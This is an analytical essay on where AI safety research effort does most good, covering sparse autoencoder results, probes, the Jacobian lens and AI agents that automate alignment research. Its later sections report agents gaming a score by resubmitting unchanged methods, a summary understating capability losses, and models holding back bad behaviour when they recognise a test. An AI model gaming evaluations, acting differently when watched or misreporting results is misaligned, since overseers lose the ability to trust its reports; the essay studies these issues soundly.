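*The Field of AI Alignment*, a deliberately harsh essay, argues that most safety researchers work on problems where progress is easier instead of the ones that need solving. It attributes this mainly to who stays in the field. People who take on a very hard problem correctly conclude after a few months that they are getting nowhere, and leave. People who take on an easier one get results, which encourage them and keep them funded, whether or not the results matter.

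A small difference in how many people stay can have a large effect. Suppose 100 people start work in each of two equally important areas, one easier than the other. If 80% stay each year in the easier area and 40% in the harder one, 51 people remain in the easier area after three years and 6 in the harder one. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. According to the essay, many people also turn away from a hard problem within seconds because they can't think of anywhere to start, and find reasons for the easier work afterwards.

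The charge partly fits interpretability, since quick, visible results are a large part of its appeal. But the essay is about alignment research in general, and its example of an easy area is debate between models. It assumes that most researchers are looking in the wrong place and tries only to explain why, though it concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. If the charge is correct, moving people from interpretability to another popular area wouldn't help much. The essay instead proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past their doctorate, who it claims can make progress on the hardest problems.

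Ngo saw rapid feedback as a mark of good basic science, while the essay treats visible progress as a trap. The disagreement is about whether the feedback measures the right thing. A researcher can learn in an afternoon that a probe finds deception in a toy example, but this helps only if success on toy examples predicts success on real ones. Researchers have to check this for each method, and the number of people who use a method isn't enough to show that it holds.

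One reply to complaints about crowding is that researchers can't simply switch areas. Nanda thinks many people in AI safety assume they can, and so pay too much attention to how neglected an area is. He believes he would be much less effective elsewhere, even ignoring everything he has learned about interpretability, because he is motivated by quick feedback. This is a good reason for established specialists to stay, but a weaker one for beginners, who have less expertise to lose and often don't yet know what suits them. Nanda likewise advises anyone who is fairly indifferent between areas to choose a more neglected one.

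Another reply is that interpretability trains people who later move to other areas of safety research. Segerie called it a honeypot because it was very successful at bringing technical people into safety research, though he thought most of them would then do more good in another area. If they do move, the large number of beginners in interpretability partly benefits those other areas.

It is hard to say how often this happens. MATS reports that 75% of its fellows from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Most therefore stay in the wider field, but the figure doesn't show whether they changed areas within it. In a survey, MATS alumni most often named better research or technical skills and a stronger résumé as benefits, and they could take both to another area. The 123 respondents chose to take part, so they were probably more successful and more committed than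 average. Researchers can also leave safety altogether, since much of what they learn in interpretability is useful to any company that builds AI.

### What a head count leaves out

Taken at face value, the 2025 figures show about 11 people in interpretability for every one in AI control. Under the logarithmic model, the next person would achieve less in interpretability than in control unless interpretability was at least 11 times as broad or as important. But nearly all of the 11 people counted under control are at Redwood Research. If the large companies and government institutes in the table have another 20 people working on control who are counted under other headings, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1, and the next person could easily achieve more in interpretability.

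Parts of interpretability may be badly overcrowded while others have almost nobody, and even a perfect count of researchers would not show how many are working on the same questions. Nanda said in 2025 that some people were still working out how small networks perform simple algorithms, a topic that had been popular three years earlier but that he no longer found very productive. He wanted the field to spread out over more approaches.

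A large field can also have high marginal returns because its problem is large. Cancer research employs far more people than research on most rare diseases, yet an extra cancer researcher may still save more lives. A field may also grow quickly because its early results suggest there is much more to find, so fast growth doesn't show that returns have fallen. Finding out whether later researchers achieved less requires comparing their results with earlier researchers' results, preferably on a single method that both groups used.

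## Did returns diminish in research on sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders are the best available test of whether later interpretability researchers achieved less than earlier ones. Much of the field worked on them between late 2023 and early 2025, and most of that work reported the same two measurements, so the results are fairly easy to compare. In a progress update from that period, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

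### What researchers hoped for

The training objective described earlier is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the total strength of the dictionary entries that the autoencoder uses. Researchers hoped that sparse descriptions would also be meaningful, so that the dictionary would contain the concepts the model itself uses. This would make monitoring, steering and finding circuits easier.

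But the penalty doesn't always reward meaningful entries. Suppose a text about a pig produces the activations (4, 3), where the first number stands for "mammal" and the second for "pig". With one entry for each concept, the autoencoder needs strengths of 4 and 3, so the penalty is 7λ. A single entry pointing along (0.8, 0.6) gives the same activations at a strength of 5, which reduces the penalty to 5λ. Training therefore favours a "pig" entry that includes the mammal direction, together with a "mammal" entry that stays inactive for pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone monitoring the "mammal" entry would miss every pig, and monitoring a "deception" entry might miss a common kind of deception for the same reason.

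The penalty also makes entries too weak. If λ is 1, lowering an entry's strength from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues solved this problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty. Their version keeps the k strongest entries for each word, sets the rest to zero and minimises the reconstruction error alone. Absorption can still happen, because merging two entries frees a place for a third.

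### Scaling up to GPT-4

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations. Autoencoders this large often have many dead entries, which have stopped activating altogether. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of entries died in some of their tests, and they reduced this to 7%. They report that only 12 million of the 34 million entries in an earlier Anthropic autoencoder were alive. If Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from that autoencoder, the number of usable features was much smaller.

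They also fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of entries n and the number k active at once. With k = 32, it works out to about

error = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

where an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activations:

| Entries in the dictionary | Error according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.30 |
| 256 million (beyond the sizes tested) | 0.26 |
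| Unlimited | 0.20 |

The first sixteenfold increase in dictionary size lowers the error by 0.06 and the second by 0.04. Returns to dictionary size clearly diminish, but these figures don't measure returns to the number of researchers. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

To see how much the error mattered, the researchers put the rewritten activations back into GPT-4 and measured its loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the performance that GPT-4 loses with the same activations set to zero. This is a popular measure, but almost any result looks good on it because setting the activations to zero wrecks the model. For example, if the loss is normally 2, rises to 15 with zeros, and is 2.24 with the rewritten activations, the autoencoder scores (15 − 2.24)/(15 − 2), or 98%.

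Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. They found it would take 10% of what was used to train GPT-4.

The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If it falls as compute to the power −0.05, a model with 10% higher loss matches one trained with 1.1⁻²⁰, or about 15%, of the compute. A model with 12% higher loss, as in the example, matches one trained with about 10%. So even a perfect explanation of every entry would explain a much weaker model than GPT-4. Nobody could explain every entry, either. Gao and colleagues said many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, still didn't correspond clearly to a single concept.

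### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Lower reconstruction error is useful only if it helps people do something else. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it may learn irrelevant cues from its training examples. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful dictionary entries to be less likely to learn such cues, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

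They trained both kinds of probe on one collection of requests and tested them on other collections, which used different jailbreaks. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The ordinary probe scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 entries fit them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

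The researchers then trained ordinary probes on the rewritten activations to test whether the autoencoder had lost important information. On familiar requests, these probes scored less than 0.002 below probes trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar requests they scored 0.048 below. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests, where a working safety monitor is most important.

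The comparison was unfair to the sparse autoencoder in one respect. The autoencoder had helped the researchers notice that only the harmless training requests contained questions, and they corrected this before training the final probes. Without that correction, the ordinary probe might have learned to look for question marks. The researchers also came to doubt whether even a perfect autoencoder should be expected to win, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

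Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had been on a front page. They made the tasks harder by providing few examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelling some examples, or changing the inputs between training and testing. When examples were few or one answer was rare, they tested whether a researcher who already had five ordinary methods would gain by adding sparse autoencoders, which comes close to measuring the method's marginal value. On average, there was no gain. When examples were mislabelled or the inputs changed, they compared single probes directly, and the sparse autoencoder again had no advantage on average.

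One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A dictionary entry that seemed to represent living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. It did not activate on the French phrase at all.

Results that favoured sparse autoencoders tended to depend on a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes. When both read only the last word of a text, the sparse autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of tasks. They won on 19.6% when they could use the whole text, but only 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use it. The blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this happening repeatedly to researchers who "really wanted SAEs to win".

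### Eight designs in fifteen months

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. If the research was making the method more useful, newer designs should have made better probes. They did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual autoencoders.

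*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. One measure checks whether someone can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Later designs improved on the original in several ways. But the designs that reconstructed activations best were often not the best at anything else, and ordinary baselines still beat sparse autoencoders on several tasks.

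The clearest exception to the usual pattern was a design called Matryoshka, which trains several dictionaries of increasing size, each inside the next. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest has no room for a separate "pig" entry, so its "mammal" entry has to cover pigs as well. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures despite a slightly higher reconstruction error than some rivals, so judging designs by that error alone would have meant rejecting the most promising one.

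As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, reconstruction improved and individual entries became easier to interpret. But most designs became worse at keeping separate concepts apart, perhaps because a larger dictionary has room for more specialised entries that absorb parts of general ones. Matryoshka was the only design that got better at separating concepts as it grew. On many measures, most of the improvement from training came in the first tenth of it.

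### DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were disheartening but would not have changed their plans on their own. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results, including AxBench's on steering and those from an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the successes with clear baselines involved rather niche or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperformed other methods. The team made basic research on the method a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

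The researchers still saw some use in the method, because a dictionary can draw attention to something nobody had thought to look for. It helped them notice the question marks in their training data, for example, and they weren't sure they would ever have found these using only probes, unless they had read the data by hand. By late 2025 the team advised using sparse autoencoders for exploration, then collecting labelled examples once there was something specific to study.

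Sparse autoencoders have a real advantage in exploration, but it is easy to exaggerate because ordinary probes can lead to some of the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found a dictionary entry that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of those labels were doubtful, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. But an ordinary probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a dictionary entry for punctuation helped the researchers discover that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. An ordinary probe gave them the same clue, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over a large collection of other text.

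The dictionary mostly saves effort, because someone has often already trained it and labelled its entries. It can also separate several cues that a single probe would combine. This is consistent with the audits described earlier, in which sparse autoencoders helped investigators, but so did searching the training text.

### Low returns or diminishing ones?

People who say that research on sparse autoencoders hit diminishing returns usually mean that a lot of work produced disappointing results. Those results have at least three explanations, and only one involves diminishing returns in the strict sense.

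Researchers may have used up the easy improvements. The formula for GPT-4 and the small gains from longer training both fit this explanation. *SAEBench* also found that most designs had similar reconstruction errors when autoencoders used between 100 and 500 entries at once, so there was little left to gain from another design of the same kind. But if usefulness had followed this pattern, early designs would have improved results on practical tasks much more than later ones did. On the probing tasks, no design from the first to the last had a consistent advantage over ordinary probes, so by that measure returns were low from the beginning.

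Alternatively, researchers may have made steady progress towards the wrong target. Gao and colleagues had warned that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active entry per word, by having a separate entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would explain nothing. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

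More varied benchmarks help only if they are accurate. Researchers typically justify a new design by a small improvement on a benchmark, and others then build on the design that scored higher. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that when the benchmark is noisy, people will adopt changes that don't help and overlook some that do. If one design is truly 1 point better than another, and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the better design will lose about 36% of comparisons. The paper checks six of *SAEBench*'s evaluations on artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features, which make it possible to calculate how good an autoencoder really is.

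Fifteen months may also have been too short a time to judge the method. Matryoshka made substantial progress on absorption with a fairly small change to the training objective. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that someone will eventually fix. They recommended that future work stop pursuing small gains in reconstruction and instead choose a known fault, find its cause and check that a change removes it.

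The wrong target seems the best of the three explanations. The design that improved most on the wider set of measures addressed a specific fault in exchange for slightly higher reconstruction error. This doesn't rule out the other two explanations. A proper test for diminishing returns would also need a count of the researcher-years that went into the method before and after each improvement. Publication dates are a poor substitute because they don't show how many people worked on each design or how many designs failed.

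### What came afterwards

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point but not how the model computed them. Transcoders, a close relative, learn to predict the output of one of the model's feedforward layers from its input, using a sparse dictionary. Each transcoder approximates a step of the computation, and researchers can link the steps into circuits. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to trace how a model adds two numbers, and found that its method differed from the one it described when asked. Transcoders also trade accuracy against sparsity, so they can suffer from absorption. Smith and colleagues included transcoders when they predicted that techniques based on sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field soon.

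Natural language autoencoders don't use a dictionary. They succeeded in the earlier audit, where a comparable sparse autoencoder failed, which was progress on the same task. But they didn't help predict ordinary mistakes, so the improvement hasn't extended to every task.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that doesn't need to train a dictionary. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. For each layer, they calculate how a small change to the activations h would alter the activations in the final layer, for the current word and all later ones, and average the answer over a thousand prompts:

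J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

To read a particular set of activations, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words form a short description. Averaging over many prompts separates the words the model is generally likely to output from influences on its output that occurred only once. Each direction also has a word attached, so researchers don't have to guess its meaning from examples, as they do with an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

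The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space, and they can change its contents. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a Spanish passage, its J-space contains "Spanish". If the researchers replace "Spanish" with "French", the model identifies the passage as French, gives "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and names the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continues the passage in Spanish. Anthropic also reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

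This discovery gives another reason to doubt reconstruction error as a measure of progress. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer's activations. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct 90% of the variance and still lose the part that the model uses to reason. An autoencoder with 16 million entries had an error of 0.30 by the formula for GPT-4, more than three times the J-space's share. These figures show that the standard objective rewards preserving the J-space only slightly, but they come from different models and don't prove that existing autoencoders miss it.

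The Jacobian lens has also produced some promising results in audits. It displayed "reward" and "bias" in the model trained to please reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. When Sonnet 4.5 was in an artificial test, words such as "fake" sometimes appeared, and removing the representations of such words could bring out bad behaviour that the model had held back. The first two models had been deliberately misaligned, so a reader knew which words would count as a success. It would be harder to tell important words from irrelevant ones in an unfamiliar model.

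The lens also has limits that testing will not remove. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. It also misses much of what a model does automatically. For example, language models count the characters in a line to know when to start a new one, but Dehaene and colleagues note that this count stays out of the J-space unless a task specifically requires it. An automatic bias might stay out of it too.

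### From one method to a whole field

Even if returns to sparse autoencoders diminished, returns to interpretability research as a whole need not have. Suppose every method yields 8 units of benefit in its first year, then 4, 2 and 1 in the next three. Researchers who stay with one method for four years get 15 units. If they switch to a new one after two years, they get 8 + 4 + 8 + 4, or 24. This example assumes that a good new method is available when they switch, which isn't guaranteed. It also treats the methods as independent, but later ones use ideas from sparse autoencoders. Natural language autoencoders still use the reconstruction error, and Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space using sparse combinations of directions.

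Linear probes also read a model's internals, so when they detect harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, the best tool still comes from interpretability. That result gave donors a reason to move money from one kind of interpretability to another. The case for the whole field became weaker when deleting gendered words worked about as well as SHIFT, or when searching the training text worked as well as reading activations, because the simpler method didn't need the model's internals.

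Sparse autoencoders are also not a typical method. Researchers studied them so heavily because the first results were unusually exciting, and methods chosen for that reason tend to disappoint later, even if returns in the rest of the field are steady. But this was one of the field's largest research efforts, so its results count for more than those of a method that a few people tried briefly.

Some of the most useful work on sparse autoencoders came late, when the area was already crowded. A few small teams compared them with ordinary probes, and the results helped persuade one of the leading groups to change direction. Suppose a test takes two researcher-years and convinces 20 people to spend the next year on work that is 50% more productive. The gain equals ten researcher-years at the old rate, five times the time spent on the test. Similar tests a year earlier would probably have been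 even more valuable. DeepMind's team later said that in the six months after the first major results in 2023, it had learned little about whether the method would do what people hoped, because it had mostly measured reconstruction.

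## Where would the next researcher or dollar do most good?

DeepMind's team moved people off sparse autoencoders because it thought they would achieve more elsewhere. Economists' general rule for such choices is to move resources from uses where the last unit adds little to uses where it would add more, until the marginal return is the same everywhere. A use gets nothing if its first unit would add less than the last unit in the others.

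Donors should compare options by how much each reduces risk per dollar. Suppose another researcher costs $300,000 a year and would reduce risk by 6 units, while $100,000 of computing power would help the existing researchers reduce it by 3. The researcher would reduce risk more in total, but only by 20 units per million dollars, compared with 30 for the computing power. The donor should buy computing power until its return falls to 20 units per million dollars.

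### Applying the rule without measurements

Nobody has figures for how much good one more researcher or dollar would do in each research area. Researchers can measure how often a probe misses a cyberattack, but not how much the probe lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers in different areas also report their results in different units, and even a good record of past work would show only the average return, not the return on the next researcher or dollar.

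Moderate errors in applying the rule do little harm. If two equally important areas have logarithmic returns and share 200 researchers, the best split is 100 in each. A split of 120 and 80 achieves as much as 98 in each would, because √(120 × 80) is about 98, so the error wastes the equivalent of about four researchers. A split of 180 and 20 achieves only as much as 60 in each, which wastes the equivalent of 80. Funders therefore gain much more from correcting gross imbalances than from fine-tuning, although they still need a rough idea of how important each area is.

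Barez and colleagues count opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. They worry that heavy investment in it could delay behavioural safeguards and leave AI systems less safe overall. The work is expensive, since training one kind of transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the leading models are far larger. They also warn that waiting to release a model until it is completely understood would delay its benefits and what people could learn from using it. They advise investors to compare the marginal safety gain with other uses of the money, which is sound advice, but they don't explain how to estimate that gain.

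One way is to break it into smaller guesses. Here are two imaginary projects that cost the same:

| | Interpretability tool | New safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that developers use it if it works | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that nobody else would have made it in time | 40% | 50% |
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they use it | 0.1 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
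| Expected reduction | 0.004 points | 0.0048 points |

The safety test comes out slightly ahead, but raising the tool's chance of working from 20% to 25% would reverse the order. An estimate like this can't decide between options this close, though it can reveal bad assumptions, for example if the tool's supporters have assumed that nobody else would ever build it.

### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published its own method for choosing projects. A researcher starts with a safety problem that people need to solve before very powerful AI arrives, such as how to test a model that can recognise tests. The researcher then finds a proxy task on today's models, such as suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Success on the proxy task should make the researcher more confident of solving the original problem. The researcher then tries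 the simplest methods first.

The programme lets researchers follow their curiosity without a proxy task for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. They then have to show that what they found helps with some task. If they can't, the team advises them to extend the period at most once.

The team also prefers settings that few people have explored. Some topics within interpretability are much more crowded than others, and the team thinks a newcomer could have a large impact much more easily by studying models that reason at length than by studying sparse autoencoders. New kinds of model keep appearing, so researchers who follow them closely may keep finding easy problems even as the field grows. The team is warier of studying very small models like GPT-2 small, because discoveries about them may not apply to leading models.

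A proxy task can mislead, as the team admits. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could score very well on a test but miss every lie that a model tells without writing such a statement.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, whose work on Sonnet 4.5 is the DeepMind team's favourite example, doesn't follow these rules closely. It prefers to play around with a model until it understands an odd behaviour, and finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. DeepMind's team considers this group unusually successful and expects that few others could copy it. That may be true, but one of the best results for pragmatic interpretability is also evidence for giving talented people a lot of freedom.

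### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. This was the personal opinion of Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of sparse autoencoders on GPT-4.

Gao compares testing a model from outside to fixing a program by printing a few values on each run. Each run gives a small clue, and the clues can add up to a misleading picture. A debugger, which lets a programmer stop the program and inspect it, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way with questions that behaviour can't easily settle, such as whether a model is scheming. He also expects future AI to look very different from today's models, and people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

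Gao thinks people doing ambitious research can measure their progress too. One test replaces everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. The circuit that explains why GPT-2 small writes "Mary" instead of "John" contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained the models it studied from scratch to be easy to interpret, so the comparison favours the new method. Gao accepts that this makes comparison harder, and guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

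Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that he and his colleagues can think of. He takes this as a reason to work up through easier tests, first to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and then to larger models. The zero scores also show how far the programme has to go, and he concedes that full understanding might be impossible.

A commenter on Gao's essay considers its goal unattainable because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and because even a perfect answer to a narrow question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. If the goal is only a more reliable answer, the commenter doesn't see why the work should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still likes most of the projects Gao describes and wants people to pursue them.

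Another commenter defends the ambitious programme by arguing that pragmatic tools can only help so much. Once developers use a tool's signal to choose or train models, they end up favouring models that the tool can't read, as in the earlier example where training hid gender in a third activation. Real understanding might let them correct the cause instead. This advantage is plausible, but nobody has yet had the understanding needed to test it.

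### Does planning drive out discovery?

Ngo objected to how DeepMind's team reasons about research, much as he had objected to Segerie's post. In a comment on the team's announcement, he wrote that thinking in terms of impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science. He criticized other parts of AI safety more harshly, and called pragmatic interpretability more principled than those.

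The team had already conceded much of this. It said that quick, grounded projects might well miss breakthroughs, that its own members disagreed about how much this mattered, and that some of the field should do basic science. It argues for moving people towards pragmatic work because it thinks curiosity already draws too many of them to basic science. That argument depends on how researchers are currently distributed, and the team admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

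A critic mentioned earlier also had this programme in mind when arguing in 2026 that comparisons with black-box baselines displace work on understanding. The critic's example was natural language autoencoders, which can give false descriptions of a model's activations. Nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activations that produced it, so these tools may turn out to be neither good science nor a reliable safety measure.

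DeepMind's team had partly answered this too, by allowing a proxy task to test understanding. Researchers who think they have found the cause of a behaviour can predict what changing it will do, then check. Karvonen and colleagues' quiz on ordinary model mistakes worked like this, and natural language autoencoders failed it even though they had succeeded in an audit. So researchers can measure understanding separately from success at a safety task, but they may not choose to. Gao describes a similar problem among ambitious researchers, who have little reason to use stricter tests because the results look less impressive.

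### Facts, timelines and risk

Some of these disagreements are about facts that research could uncover. Experiments can show whether explanations of small models carry over to large ones, and whether a model trained against a probe learns to evade it. A survey could count the people who work on reverse-engineering. Other disagreements depend on when very powerful AI arrives.

Suppose a pragmatic project yields 3 units of benefit a year from the start, while an ambitious one yields nothing for six years and 10 units a year after that. If dangerous AI arrives in year T, the two have achieved the same by then when

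3T = 10(T − 6)

which gives a T of about 8.6 years. Someone who expects five years should choose the pragmatic project, and someone who expects twelve should choose the ambitious one, by 60 units to 36. They can agree on everything else. The disagreement about whether future AI will resemble today's is partly of this kind, because DeepMind's team expects a resemblance mainly if powerful AI comes soon.

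Attitudes to risk matter less than they seem to when choosing between projects. Suppose one project would certainly lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18.5%, and another has a 10% chance of lowering it to zero and otherwise does nothing. The first reduces the overall chance by 1.5 percentage points and the second by 2. Anyone who cares only about avoiding the catastrophe should choose the second, even though it will probably fail. Researchers have good reason to be cautious, since they may lose years of their career to a failed project. Funders can reduce that caution by promising to support people whose ambitious projects fail.

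DeepMind's team wants more pragmatic work than there is now, and Gao wants people not to give up on ambitious work. Both could be right, since neither proposes what share of researchers each programme should have.

### Automated researchers

All of this assumes that people do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents can do some of it. They gave agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten faults in small open models:

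- sycophancy
- deception
- power seeking
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in material that the model reads
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole in a task
- concealing uncertainty.

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

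(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 50%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and who contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%.

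The comparison heavily favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts would have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 13 points on average. A 13-point error is far too small to explain the gap on deception, but it could decide a closer contest. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

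An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. People might have outperformed the agents if they'd had time to revise their ideas, but few funders could afford to have them try 150 methods.

Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents much either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents could draw on published research, most of it by people. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the initial survey of that research lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is weak evidence, but it fits the view that good human research remains useful to agents long after it is published.

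### How much did the agents use model internals?

The agents mostly trained models in ordinary ways. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model to give non-sycophantic answers that it had written itself. On power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The clearest use of model internals was against jailbreaks, where the agents combined safety training with edits to a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Andy Arditi, Nanda and colleagues had identified that direction in 2024, so the agents did use an interpretability finding.

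The experiment's design favoured training, because the agents had to submit a modified model. They could build an edited direction into its weights, but a separate probe that monitors the model wouldn't have counted. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that benchmarks can already measure, whereas the case for interpretability is strongest for faults that tests miss. Their results are a reason to expect less from the next interpretability researcher who works on ordinary sycophancy, but they are very little evidence about one who looks for hidden goals.

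Automated agents could also do interpretability research. Nanda has argued that the field is well suited to this because many of its experiments need little computing power. Agents that work faster than researchers shorten a project most when the researcher's work takes up most of the time. If a project takes ten days of a researcher's work and one day of computing, agents that do the researcher's part ten times faster would cut the total from 11 days to two. A project with ten days of each would fall only from 20 days to 11.

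Language models can already describe a sparse autoencoder's features, and Barez and colleagues explain how a second model can check the descriptions. The second model is given only a feature's description and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. The description passes if the predictions match the real activations. One commenter on Gao's essay hopes that automation on a larger scale will make the ambitious programme feasible in time.

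### Who checks the results?

Agents can produce explanations much faster than people can check them. In their survey, Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, perhaps 5%. For a million features, that is 50,000 explanations, which would take one person about two years at five minutes each. If ten of the million were dangerously wrong, the sample would have only a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including any of them. Barez and colleagues therefore also recommend testing the agents on features that people already understand, to estimate how often the agents go wrong.

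Checking is difficult even when the results are numbers. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the agents' fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". But in the detailed results from Chen and colleagues, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because the test could reliably catch only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. No single fall was statistically convincing, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. Several of the experiments started from the same model, so the true odds are less extreme, but the fixes probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

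The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Honest agents could still mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research depend on judgements that are hard to supervise. Agents may make systematic mistakes in these parts that neither people nor other agents notice. An undetected mistake would be worse than a known failure to align the next model, because researchers would release the model believing they had aligned it. Much of interpretability carries this risk, because a description of a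 model's thoughts can be convincing but false.

### What automation makes scarce

When agents can do a job cheaply, another person doing it adds less, but whatever limits the agents becomes more valuable. Suppose research output is √(LC), where L is the amount of labour and C the amount of computing power. If ten people work in a field and agents add as much labour as 90 more, with computing power unchanged, output rises about 3.2-fold. An additional person then adds about a third as much as before, while additional computing power adds more than three times as much.

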